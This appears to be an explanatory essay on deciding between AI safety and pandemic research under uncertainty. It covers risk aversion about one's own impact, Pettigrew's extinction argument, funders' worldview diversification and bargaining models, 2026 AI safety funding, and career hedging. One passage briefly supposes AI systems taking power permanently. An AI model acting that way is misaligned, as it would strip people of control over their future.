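Option A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, while option B gives it an even chance of 10 or, as long as x is above zero, something better than 20. B then stochastically dominates A, which means that it is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some. Someone who cares only about the world should therefore choose B.

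Once we subtract what would have happened anyway, A makes a difference of 10 whichever way the coin lands, while B makes a difference of 0 on heads and 20 + x on tails. Someone who is averse to risk in their own contribution will choose A if x is small enough. If they value a difference by its square root, they will prefer A until x reaches 20. (The paper gives a limit of 2.5, but the two square-root values are equal at 20.) At x = 15, for example, they would choose an even chance of 10 or 20 for the world over an even chance of 10 or 35.

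The second case involves two people, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small harm equivalent to losing x lives, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that if both people choose them, exactly one will succeed. If x is small, each prefers the safe project because it guarantees a personal contribution. Together they save the equivalent of 4 − 2x lives, whereas if both had taken the risk, they would have saved four for certain with no harm. With x = 0.5, the square-root rule leads them to save the equivalent of three lives instead of four.

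AI safety could easily contain cases like this. Suppose that one of two approaches to controlling AI will work and nobody knows which. If two researchers each take a different approach, one of them is certain to succeed, but each has a 50% chance of wasting a career. If both choose safer work because of that risk, neither approach gets tried.

Well-meaning people can also fail as a group because they misjudge each other's plans or disagree about the facts. But Greaves and colleagues prove that if people have the same credences and all maximise the expected goodness of the world, at least one of the best joint plans is stable, meaning nobody has a reason to leave it if the others follow it. Rio and Renzo have the same information, so only their concern with their own contributions can explain their failure. Aversion to ambiguity about one's own impact can cause a group to fail in the same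 way.

### Defences of wanting to make a difference

A natural defence is that people want their lives to mean something. If the PhD spends 40 years on safety research that turns out not to matter, the sacrifice seems to have been for nothing, even if the decision was a good one. Greaves and colleagues find this understandable but doubt that it is coherent. If the life is supposed to be meaningful because it is benevolent, choosing an option that is worse for the world undermines that meaning. Their reply has less force against someone who openly wants some personal achievement as well as a better world. Such a person can ask how much expected good they are willing to give up for that achievement.

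Another defence is to care about the difference that one's group makes. Rio and Renzo would then both take the risk. A safety researcher who thinks of the field's success as partly their own can be averse to failure and still accept a tiny chance of personally making a difference. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only those two people. If it included everyone, its members would care about how the world goes, which is ordinary benevolence.

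*Better difference-making views*, a forum post whose author sympathises with this kind of risk aversion, tries to repair it. The post also adds a practical objection to those in the paper. Almost anything we do eventually changes the weather, so acting might cause a tornado or prevent one. Even if the two chances are equal, a person who gives extra weight to harm they cause will count the tornado they might cause more heavily than the one they might prevent. Applied consistently, this weighting favours doing nothing.

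One repair is to give less than proportional weight to very large harms as well as to very large benefits, which removes the bias towards inaction. Another is to match the best outcomes of acting with the best outcomes of not acting, and the worst with the worst, before comparing them. This always respects stochastic dominance, but it no longer measures a person's difference by what their action would have changed in each particular situation. In defence of the original view, the post adds that someone who violates stochastic dominance may still do better on some outcomes of the coin toss, as option A does on heads, so it isn't obvious that they have made a mistake.

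Some repairs can give people who dislike long shots more reason to take them. If the PhD compares the two jobs directly, instead of comparing each with doing nothing, turning down the long shot could mean allowing a catastrophe that the PhD would have prevented. Giving extra weight to that loss can make the long shot more attractive than it is under plain expected value.

### How much each attitude reorders causes

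Laura Duffy's Rethink Priorities report *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* quantifies these attitudes. Duffy modelled donations to projects that reduce existential risk, to campaigns against cages for egg-laying hens, and to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. She divided the existential-risk projects into risky and cautious ones. The risky projects have larger expected effects than the cautious ones but are more likely to do nothing or make things worse. She modelled both kinds twice, once with benefits lasting 100 to 1,000 years and once with benefits lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

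The table's scores are orders of magnitude per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good, and −3 means a result below −1,000, which is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Averse to making no difference | Averse to ambiguity about the change in risk | Averse to a bad world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
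| Risky, long-lasting benefits | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Cautious, long-lasting benefits | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter benefits | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Cautious, shorter benefits | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risky project with long-lasting benefits ranks first under expected value and under aversion to a bad world. Under moderate aversion to making no difference, all four existential-risk projects become worse than doing nothing, because the model gives extra weight to the chance that they backfire. This level of aversion isn't unusual. A risk-neutral person would give up saving 10 people for certain for any chance above 1% of saving 1,000. Someone who needs at least a 3% chance to make that trade is averse enough to reject all four projects.

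The column for aversion to ambiguity is the most useful for choosing among safety projects. It gives a project credit for lowering the probability of catastrophe, whether or not the catastrophe would have happened, and penalises uncertainty about how much the project lowers it. Risky projects score much lower under this approach, while cautious ones keep their scores. Aversion to ambiguity gives a PhD no reason to leave the field, but a strong reason to avoid work that might speed up dangerous AI.

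The scores are rough, since Duffy describes many of the inputs as guesses. The scores for hens also depend on how much a hen can suffer compared with a person. The model covers generic projects that donors might fund, not AI safety careers. The reversals between columns are more informative than any single score, because the inputs stay the same and only the attitude to risk changes.

### Could risk aversion count against preventing extinction?

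In the PhD's example, aversion to a bad world favours safety research because catastrophe is the worst possible outcome. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) considers what follows if something is worse than extinction. Pettigrew compares four futures and supposes that a donation to prevent extinction slightly changes their probabilities. The last column is in ten-billionths.

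| Future | Value | Probability | Change from the donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹³ | About 99.9% | +2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 |

Preventing extinction makes a long future more likely, and some long futures are terrible. Expected value still favours the donation, because it adds three times as much probability to the best future as to the worst, and the values of those two futures are equally far from zero.

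Pettigrew then applies Buchak's theory with the risk function r(p) = pⁿ and finds that the donation becomes worse than doing nothing if n is above 1.5. A person with n = 1.5 would accept 35 units for certain instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is fairly ordinary caution. The happy future starts with only a one-in-a-million chance, so at n = 1.5 the theory gives a small increase in its probability a thousandth of the weight it gives an equal increase in the probability of misery. The donation's advantage of 3 to 1 becomes a disadvantage of 0.003 to 1. With these numbers, the reversal actually starts at an n of about 1.08.

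The same calculation ranks hastening a painless extinction above doing nothing. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that a premise is wrong, and calls the argument plausible rather than definitive. Pettigrew also extends the argument to people who aren't risk-averse themselves. If a climber leads a roped group of eight and three of them would rather turn back than risk a serious fall, it seems wrong for the leader to press on just because the other five are willing. Decisions that could badly harm other people should perhaps give extra weight to the most cautious among them, and a decision about humanity's survival affects everyone.

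One can avoid this conclusion by rejecting Buchak's theory, or by holding that art, science and love make a happy future better without making a miserable one worse, though Pettigrew finds adjustments of that kind somewhat ad hoc. The conclusion also depends on the probability assigned to a long happy future. With n = 1.5 and everything else roughly the same, the donation becomes worthwhile again if that probability exceeds 11%, and many people who work to prevent extinction would put it higher. In a 2019 lecture, Buchak used the same theory but treated extinction as the disaster to avoid, and argued that money should go to preventing it before improving the health of people alive today.

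Whether risk aversion favors AI safety research depends on how the research affects the chance of the worst future, a long and miserable one. Pettigrew worries that studying the most destructive uses of AI could give malicious people a blueprint. But such a future could also come about because AI systems, or a few people who control them, take power permanently. If the PhD's research makes both such a takeover and extinction less likely, risk aversion about the world becomes a reason to do it.

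## How funders divide money between worldviews

A PhD who is unsure which assumptions about risk, values and evidence to accept still has to take one job, but a large foundation with the same doubts can fund several kinds of work at once. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, has divided its money this way for a decade and calls the practice worldview diversification.

### From one essay to a policy

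The practice goes back to *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016), an essay by a co-founder of the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy. The essay defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The beliefs can concern facts, morality or method. Someone might fund AI safety because they expect powerful AI soon, care about people who aren't born yet, and trust rough calculations about events that have never happened. A person who rejects any one of these beliefs may prefer to fund malaria nets.

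In Karnofsky's main example, GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies could spare more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. Someone who values a hen-year as much as a human year should think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the malaria charity. Someone who values a human year 100 times as much as a hen-year should still think they do 100 times as much good. Someone who thinks hens don't matter morally should see no value in the campaigns.

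Figures like these seem to favour picking one worldview. If one worldview's opportunities would be 10,000 times as good as the rest, they are the best bet even if that worldview has only a 1% chance of being right. Investors spread their money because losing everything would ruin them, but a foundation doesn't go bankrupt when its grants fail. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, which sets out the current policy, includes the same case against diversifying. With perfect information, a funder might find that one worldview offers far better opportunities than the others, and it should then spend all its money on that worldview.

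The policy lists four worldviews that Coefficient finds plausible. Global Health and Wellbeing favours measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people. Global Catastrophic Risk favours preventing unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm. Scientific and Technological Progress favours improvements in research and innovation that compound. The Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to other animals.

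Coefficient Giving's main reason for diversifying has changed since 2016. Karnofsky began with expected value and was unsure whether people could meaningfully compare the good done under different moral views. Coefficient now considers moral disagreement the most compelling argument for diversifying. It thinks the worldviews may be incommensurable, meaning that no shared scale exists for measuring them, though it acknowledges that this is controversial.

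Funding several fields also preserves option value, because a funder that already has staff and grantees in a field can expand there quickly if its views change. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls working mostly on global health and doubting at first that AI safety was as important or tractable as colleagues thought. Berger now considers rapid AI progress the default. Because the organisation had funded AI safety since 2015, it had a team ready to spend more when its leadership became more worried.

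This argument supports a small programme in each field better than a large one. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on a cause, with one to three others who knew enough to give feedback, but he expected the benefit of adding more staff to fall quickly. A funder needs a different argument to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars on each of several worldviews.

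### Ten worldviews, one of them five times as good

Diminishing returns can provide an argument for dividing money between worldviews. Karnofsky guessed that in fields such as AI safety and farm animal welfare, once spending passes tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. He then imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the other nine.

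Suppose a funder splits its budget evenly among ten worldviews, and the nine ordinary ones achieve 1 unit of good each while the best achieves 5, for a total of 14. Giving the best worldview the whole budget multiplies its money by ten but only doubles the good it achieves, for a total of 10. The even split does more good, even though nine-tenths of the money goes to worldviews that achieve only a fifth as much with the same amount.

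A funder can do better than an even split. If returns are logarithmic, as they may roughly be across a research field, the best division gives each worldview money in proportion to its weight. Giving x dollars to a worldview with weight w does w × ln(x) of good, and the next dollar adds w/x. The total is highest when the next dollar adds the same amount everywhere, which requires each x to be proportional to its w. Here the best worldview has a weight of 5 and the other nine have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 14. The best worldview should get 5/14 of the money, or 36%, and each of the others 1/14, or 7%.

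With constant returns, the best worldview should get everything, since that produces 50 units, compared with 14 for the even split. Karnofsky's own rule of thumb lies between these cases. If a tenfold increase in funding always doubles the good done, the best worldview should get ten times as much as each of the others, or 10/19 of the budget. The table applies that rule to four divisions.

| Division | Share for the best worldview | Total good |
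|---|---|---|
| Even split | 10% | 14 units |
| In proportion to the weights | 36% | 15.5 units |
| Best division under Karnofsky's rule | 53% | 15.7 units |
| Everything to the best worldview | 100% | 10 units |

The three mixed divisions differ by about 12%, so a funder that gets the exact shares wrong loses little, while one that backs a single worldview loses much more. But this assumes the best worldview is only five times as good as each of the others. Under Karnofsky's rule, giving it everything beats an even split once it is more than nine times as good. With logarithmic returns, a worldview 1,000 times as good as each of the others should get 99% of the money.

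Karnofsky accepts that diminishing returns can't outweigh differences of several orders of magnitude. But he thinks the plausible worldviews are roughly comparable in value, partly because he doubts that explicit expected-value calculations should decide the question. That is hard to reconcile with the hen figures unless one gives those calculations very little weight. The assumption of logarithmic returns also guarantees every worldview some money, because it implies that the first dollars in a field are enormously valuable. A funder who relies on this assumption needs some evidence that a field's first projects are that good.

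Small donors have much less reason to diversify, since their gifts hardly change what the next dollar achieves. Karnofsky would not recommend diversifying to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone who is highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### Why p is easier to handle than moral disagreement

A funder can treat disagreement about the probability of AI catastrophe in the same way. Suppose it divides its money between safety research and pandemic research, gives them the PhD's weights of 20 × p and 1, and expects logarithmic returns from both. Safety research should then get

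20 × p / (20 × p + 1)

of the money.

| Probability of catastrophe | Share for safety research | Share for pandemic research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 98% |
| 1% | 17% | 83% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 91% | 9% |

A modest error in p is much less serious for a funder than it looks, because the funder only has to adjust its budget. Moving p from 4% to 6% raises the share for safety research from 44% to 55%, whereas the PhD has to switch jobs when p passes 5%.

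The funder still has to decide how to combine the four advisers' estimates. If it uses the arithmetic mean, 15.3%, safety research gets 75% of the money. If it instead gives each adviser a quarter of the budget to divide as they think best, safety research gets 44%. When the advisers disagree only about facts, the 75% allocation does more expected good. They can agree on what a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, so the possibility that the most worried adviser is right deserves weight in proportion to the stakes.

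Competing moral views have no such common measure. Suppose a funder finds two views equally credible. A human matters as much as 100 hens on one view and a million hens on the other. If the funder measures everything in humans, a hen is worth on average about 1/200 of a human. If it measures everything in hens, a human is worth on average about 500,000 hens. Both calculations use the same views and credences, but their answers differ by a factor of 2,500.

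Many disputes about AI safety combine both kinds of disagreement. Two people might agree on p but disagree about L, the value a catastrophe would destroy, because only one of them thinks that preventing the birth of future generations is a loss comparable to killing people alive today. A funder can average people's estimates of p, but averaging their values of L raises the same problem as in the hen example.

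Coefficient Giving bases its allocations mostly on how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that it will not maximise impact by any single standard. This avoids having to choose a common unit, but the lack of a common measure doesn't determine what share each worldview should get, and the policy has no precise formula for it.

In practice, Coefficient Giving also makes comparisons that require a common scale. In the 2025 letter, it describes trying to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them, so that an additional dollar would do about as much good in any of its funds. If the worldviews share no scale, that goal makes sense only within each one. The letter also mentions "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", which presumably depend on judgement.

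### Sempere's objection to fixed budgets

Sempere, in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, points out that a funder that gives each cause a fixed annual budget still implicitly sets exchange rates between causes. Suppose four grants cost the same. The funder pays for a health grant worth 10 health units and rejects an animal grant worth 2 animal units. It also pays for an animal grant worth 3 animal units and rejects a health grant worth 5 health units. These choices imply that a health unit is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 animal units. Next year's opportunities will differ, so the same budgets may imply a rate outside that range.

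The inconsistency can cost both causes something. In an invented example, the last $1 million for each cause achieves the following.

| | Malaria programme | Hen programme |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 250 lives saved | 50 million hens helped |
| Year 2 | 150 lives saved | 100 million hens helped |

If the funder moves $1 million from hens to malaria in the first year and moves it back in the second, it saves 100 more lives and helps 50 million more hens, although each programme's two-year total stays the same. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes things better by at least one standard and no worse by any other.

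In this example the funder doesn't need to know how many hens are worth one life. The malaria programme could spend $1 million early, and the hen programme could save $1 million for a better year. Sempere quotes Open Philanthropy's plan to create separate "buckets" of capital, each with its own standards for deciding whether to make a grant or save the money. Sempere takes the plan as a sign of inconsistent values, but being able to save money within each bucket would give the funder much of the gain it misses with fixed annual budgets.

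Open Philanthropy also liked the principle of funding an unusually good opportunity under one worldview when this sacrifices only a modest, ordinary amount of good under another. Sempere finds this informal trade inelegant. He would rather have the funder state how much it values results in each cause, then move money until the last dollar given to each does equal good.

Coefficient Giving follows this approach within global health, where the units are similar. In July 2026 it announced that it was lowering the bar for its own health and wellbeing grants from about 2,000 times the value of a cash gift to someone on $50,000 a year to about 1,000 times (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*). The new bar is about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, compared with 6 for GiveWell's own bar at the time. GiveWell was therefore turning down better opportunities than some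 Coefficient would accept, which gave Coefficient a reason to raise its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion.

Doing the same across all causes would require much better estimates. Sempere considers them fairly advanced for global health, at an early stage for animals and very rudimentary for work on the long-term future. He guesses that better ones would cost less than $10 million. Sempere worked for an organisation that does this research, which may bias his guess, but $10 million is small compared with a fortune of tens of billions. The research could show a funder the assumptions behind its current budgets, though it can't settle how much a hen matters.

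### Bargains between worldviews

Karnofsky suggested treating worldviews as people with different values who make an agreement before learning which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will spend some of it on what the others care about. Under his rule of thumb, a rich person who gave up nine-tenths of the money would still achieve half as much by their own standard as if they had kept it all, while the others would gain a great deal, so everyone has a reason to accept the agreement in advance.

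A moral parliament extends the idea by having the funder imagine delegates who represent different worldviews. Each worldview gets seats in proportion to the funder's credence in it, and the funder asks what budget the delegates would adopt. The result depends on the parliament's rules. Suppose a funder has 60% credence in worldview A and 40% in worldview B, each worldview's delegates care only about their own projects, and returns are constant.

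| Rule | Division of the money |
|---|---|
| Follow the most credible worldview | All to A |
| Multiply each worldview's stakes by its credence | All to A, unless B's stakes are more than 1.5 times as high |
| Nash bargaining | 60% to A, 40% to B |

Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, with each gain raised to the power of its credence. If A gets a share x, the quantity to maximise is

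x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4,

which is highest at x = 0.6. Measuring B's good in units a million times smaller would multiply the whole expression by a constant and leave the best x unchanged. This is why bargaining works without a shared scale of value.

It also gives some support to dividing money in proportion to credence. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no existing theory of moral uncertainty supported it. They developed a new bargaining theory to fill the gap.

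The outcome of a bargain between two worldviews, A and B, depends on what each would get if the talks failed. If A and B were equally credible, each would get half the money. If A would get 30% without a deal and B would get nothing, Nash bargaining would give A 65%. Sempere objects that negotiated values therefore depend on arbitrary facts about who had the stronger position, and suspects that most funders would do better to decide directly how much they value each result.

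Bargaining is most useful when some projects appeal to both sides. Suppose one team judges its grants by the people they help soon, another judges them by their effect on the long-term future, and each has $1 million. Spending $1 million on either team's favourite project produces 10 units of value by that team's standard and none by the other's. Spending it on a system for detecting new pathogens produces 7 units by both standards. A team acting alone will fund its favourite and get 10 units. If both agree to fund detection, their combined $2 million produces 14 units by each team's standard. Teams with separate budgets would miss this gain if they didn't bargain, however well each managed its own money.

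### Turning worldviews into a budget

Rethink Priorities has built tools that carry out such calculations. Its Moral Parliament Tool represents worldviews as delegates who divide money among charitable projects. In May 2026, the organization launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a related model to divide donations among eight funds working on global health, animal welfare, AI safety, pandemics and nuclear weapons (Rethink Priorities, 2026). A public version, the Donor Compass, lets donors enter their own beliefs.

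Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a model for dividing a budget between funds. The model starts with a range of estimates of what each fund achieves, in units suited to the fund's work. It then scores every fund under each worldview, using that worldview's moral weights, attitude to risk and way of treating distant effects. It allocates the money $2 million at a time, lowering a fund's score as its budget grows. Six rules, including Nash bargaining, each produce a complete budget, and the final budget is a weighted average of the six.

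In this model, p affects AI safety's share in two ways. A higher chance of catastrophe makes prevention more valuable. The model also reduces other funds' scores by X under worldviews in which a near-term AI catastrophe has probability X, because the catastrophe could cut short the good those funds do.

The averages are less precise than they look because they rest on many uncertain judgements. In earlier research on cause prioritisation, Rethink Priorities found that small changes to the list of projects could radically change the results. According to the methodology, modest changes in how one divides extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war can also shift a large part of the budget.

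Nick Laing, a commenter on the launch, worried that the researchers' backgrounds leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk, which could influence hundreds of subjective choices. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased, and that publishing the assumptions lets critics identify specific mistakes. Publication does make errors easier to find, but it doesn't show that the many small judgements balance out. A rival model by people with different backgrounds would be a better test. Both men said they would welcome broader expertise or competing models.

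The fund has directed little money so far. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that its first distribution was more than $700,000. Coefficient committed about 500 times as much to AI safety in August 2026 alone.

### Dividing money within AI safety

Projects within AI safety are much easier to compare, because most aim to reduce the same danger. In principle, a funder can rank them by how much of the risk each removes. Suppose a funder believes that exactly one of two research agendas will work, and gives the first a 70% chance and the second 30%. If returns to funding are logarithmic, the funder should split the money 70 to 30. If returns are constant, all the money should go to the first agenda.

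In the 2025 letter, Coefficient Giving says that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and supports work that looks useful in many possible futures. Its giving to technical safety research more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million across more than 200 grants. A funder of this size can support two rival approaches at once, so it doesn't have to choose between them as the two researchers did when each avoided the approach that might waste a career.

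Funders should divide money between early and late AGI in a similar way. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives within five years and a 70% chance that it arrives later. Money spent now may be worth more if AGI arrives early, because the funder won't have another chance to spend it. If it is worth twice as much, the weights are 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so work designed for early AGI should get 46% of the money, more than the 30% probability of early AGI.

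Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes one team that plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years, while the others are organised by subject and hedge across possible dates. The post's author thinks most of the work is worth doing even if powerful AI arrives later. For such work, the funder gives up little by preparing for an early date. It gives up more if that means passing over a ten-year project that could transform the field but would come too late if AI arrives early.

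The Survival and Flourishing Fund diversifies by consulting different evaluators. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that in 2026, 12 part-time recommenders worked across three tracks called Main, Freedom and Fairness. The fund had expected to give $2–4 million through the Freedom track but recommended $31.2 million, more than twice as much as in the Main track. These flexible budgets avoid the problem Sempere described, but they make the division depend heavily on which evaluators the fund consults.

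Funders also have to divide their staff's time, which Coefficient Giving still considers its main constraint. Helping to start a new organisation can take far more of a grantmaker's time per dollar than renewing a grant, but it may allow much larger grants later. A short-staffed team should therefore compare options by what they achieve per hour of staff time as well as per dollar.

### What the 2026 spending implies

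Spending on AI safety is growing very quickly. Manifund compiled the following figures as of 1 November 2026. Many are estimates, some money is counted twice, and Macroscopic's figure covers all the causes it supports.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
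| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | About $0.57 billion | About $1.85 billion |

If returns were logarithmic and the set of good projects had stayed the same, this threefold increase would have cut the value of the next dollar by about two-thirds. But the set of good projects has probably grown. According to the 2025 letter, more capable AI systems have made useful safety experiments easier, leaving money and talent as the main bottlenecks. A funder could therefore reasonably triple its budget without changing its estimate of p.

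*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that new philanthropic wealth could support spending of $37–100 billion a year across all causes. If AI safety received 5% of the lower figure, its funding would double. The value of the next dollar would then fall further unless the field found enough people and projects to use the money.

In 2025 Coefficient committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and $65 million to biosecurity, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Assuming logarithmic returns and the PhD's weights, that ratio would be right if p were 27%, but this isn't necessarily Coefficient's view of p.

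Inferring a funder's credence from its budget is very fragile, because diminishing returns depend on everyone's spending. Suppose other funders already put $1 billion into comparable pandemic work and nothing into AI safety. The ratio of total spending would then be about 0.33 to 1, which fits a p of only 1.6%. The same grants could come from a funder that is very worried about AI or from one that mainly thinks others neglect it. The weights are also invented, so the budget is weak evidence of anyone's actual credence.

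*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) estimates that about 50% of the money moved by effective giving organisations goes to global health, 30% to reducing catastrophic risks (up from about 20% in 2024) and 10% to animal welfare. If funders compared all these causes on one scale and accepted a hen estimate like Karnofsky's, even a factor of 100 in favour of hens would give hens about 99% of the money split between them and global health. The actual division therefore can't come from that calculation. It is consistent with funders discounting such estimates heavily, or giving each worldview a share because they don't think one scale exists.

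Coefficient's share of AI safety funding is falling, from about 72% of Manifund's total for 2025 to about 54% for 2026. This should make the field less dependent on one organisation's judgement. The newer funders also have different interests. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, while Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. But the table lists more funders than there are independent donors. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

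## How one person can choose: fit, timing and trial periods

A funder that is unsure about AI risk can pay for both safety research and pandemic research, but a scientist has only one career. If the new PhD averages the four advisers' answers, safety research is worth 3.06 units and pandemic research is worth 1, so splitting each week evenly between them would be worth about 2. One researcher can't use up a field's best opportunities the way a large funder can, so a mix of two jobs is worth no more than the average of the two.

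A career split between two fields is probably worth less than one spent in a single field, because people get better at a job with practice. Suppose a researcher's yearly output grows in proportion to the time they have spent in a field. Forty years in one field would then produce twice as much as 20 years in each of two. Real researchers don't improve steadily for 40 years, and some skills carry over between fields, but someone who keeps switching will rarely become an expert in any of them.

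Researchers diversify mostly as a group. If 300 scientists work on AI safety and 100 on pandemics, the group covers both problems even though each member works on only one. A researcher choosing between them needs to know whether either problem has too few people, and who could best fill the gap.

If returns are logarithmic, a community should divide its people in proportion to the two values, as a funder would divide its money. That means about three safety researchers for every pandemic researcher. The PhD should choose safety if the current ratio is two to one, but pandemic research if it is already four to one, even while agreeing that AI is the more important problem.

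80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* calls this way of thinking the portfolio approach. It roughly estimates how a community might divide its people even if they all agreed on priorities: 40% on the most important problem, 23% on the next one or two, 12% on research into priorities, 15% on neglected problems that might turn out to matter most, and 10% on work that is likely to succeed. The guide warns that each figure could easily be off by ten points or more, but the estimates still show how someone could rank AI safety first and be right to work on something else.

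### Who should take which job

Suppose two people, A and B, could each work on either problem, and each field has one vacancy.

| Person | Good done in safety research | Good done in pandemic research |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 units | 8 units |
| B | 6 units | 2 units |

If A takes the safety job and B the pandemic job, they do 12 units of good in total. If they swap, they do 14. A should work on pandemics, even though A is the better safety researcher and would do more good in safety than in pandemic research, because A loses 2 units by giving up the safety job and B would lose 4.

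This is a case of comparative advantage, where the best job for a person depends on what the other available people could do. It matters here because vacancies are limited and B will take whichever job A leaves. If the safety team could hire both at full value, they should both join it and do 16 units. If B is determined to work on pandemics, A should take the safety job, because otherwise nobody will.

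In the early days of 80,000 Hours, co-founder Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or to earn to give and help pay for it. Todd seemed likely to be the better chief executive and Matt the higher earner, so Todd ran it. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* describes this choice and adds that Todd might have done more good by earning to give if nobody else had been involved.

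The same guide explains why a high earner may belong in research. In its example, 30 people can each do 3 units of good directly or donate $4, and another 30 can each do 1 unit directly or donate $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If the first group does the direct work and the second group's donations fund it, the total is 90 units of good. If 20 people from the first group donate instead and fund the other 40 people to work, the total is 60.

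Comparative advantage matters most in small teams. In a large field, one more person hardly changes how much the next can contribute, and nobody can compare every candidate with every job. 80,000 Hours, which describes its conclusions as research notes, recommends starting with the job in which you would do the most good, then adjusting if you learn something about the other candidates.

An employer can often supply that information. The PhD could ask how much better they would be than the next candidate, and what that candidate would do if rejected. In the example, A is 4 units better than B in the safety job but 6 units better in the pandemic job, so A is harder to replace in pandemic research. Specialised training can create such a gap. Greg Lewis, who had qualified as a doctor, went into research on biological risks partly because few other researchers in the community had medical training.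 Someone with a PhD in virology has a similar reason to stay near biology, even if AI seems more dangerous.

People often compare themselves with the wrong group. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* gives the example of someone whose friends all start new projects and seem better at it. That person may still be unusually good at it compared with the whole field, which has few people able and willing to start projects.

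### When everyone follows the same advice

If 100 new PhDs consult the same four advisers, all 100 will choose safety research if they average the advisers' probabilities, or pandemic research if they take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2%. Either way, their career choices won't reflect the advisers' disagreement.

If each PhD followed one adviser chosen at random, about 50 would enter each field. That is more diverse, but with logarithmic returns and an average p of 15.3%, the best split would be roughly 75 to 25. To reach that split, some of the PhDs would have to notice which field the others were choosing.

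*The career and the community*, written in 2019, describes how many people first understood that the effective altruism movement mainly lacked money and went into earning to give. When the message changed to a lack of talent, many recent graduates looked for jobs in the movement's organisations, couldn't get them because they had little experience, and became disillusioned. 80,000 Hours acknowledges a similar problem with its own advice to build flexible career capital, meaning skills, connections and credentials useful in many jobs. The advice encouraged people to become consultants and software engineers instead of experts on the most pressing problems.

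Following the crowd into a field does little harm while the field is far too small, since almost everyone who joins brings it closer to the right size. It becomes harmful when the field has filled up and people are still being advised to join.

### Hedges for a single career

*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, the 2025 essay that applied cluelessness to careers, also suggested three ways for individuals to hedge: work that serves many causes, such as research on priorities or advising donors; earning to give; and specialising in one cause while other people cover the rest. Johan, who wrote it, had worked only on AI safety for two years and had become unsure whether the work did more good than harm.

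Work that serves many causes is a hedge only if the people it helps are spread across those causes. If eight in ten of the people a recruiter persuades go into AI safety, the recruiter has made mostly the same bet as a safety researcher. Johan acknowledges that people who do such work have little control over where the benefits go, and that a whole movement can go wrong if a few organisations steer it.

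Earning to give is more flexible than specializing, since a donor can choose a different cause each year, while a specialist who changes their mind has to abandon years of training and contacts. But people who grow rich may become less willing to give, and someone just starting a well-paid career may have little to donate before advanced AI arrives.

Jan, a commenter, agreed that the value of safety work was very uncertain but thought only large funders and communities should diversify, while an individual should choose the job with the highest expected value. Another commenter, Mo Putera, replied that the essay raised a more basic problem, which is that people who don't know which moral view is right or what their work will lead to may not be able to calculate an expected value at all.

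That defence makes a different objection harder to answer. A commenter called Jim asked whether Johan thought safety work was slightly more likely to do good than harm, or had no definite view. A project with a 55% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 10 units of harm is worth 1 unit on average, so it could belong in a diversified portfolio. But if nobody can say whether the chance of doing good is above or below 50%, there is no more reason to include the project than one with the opposite aim.

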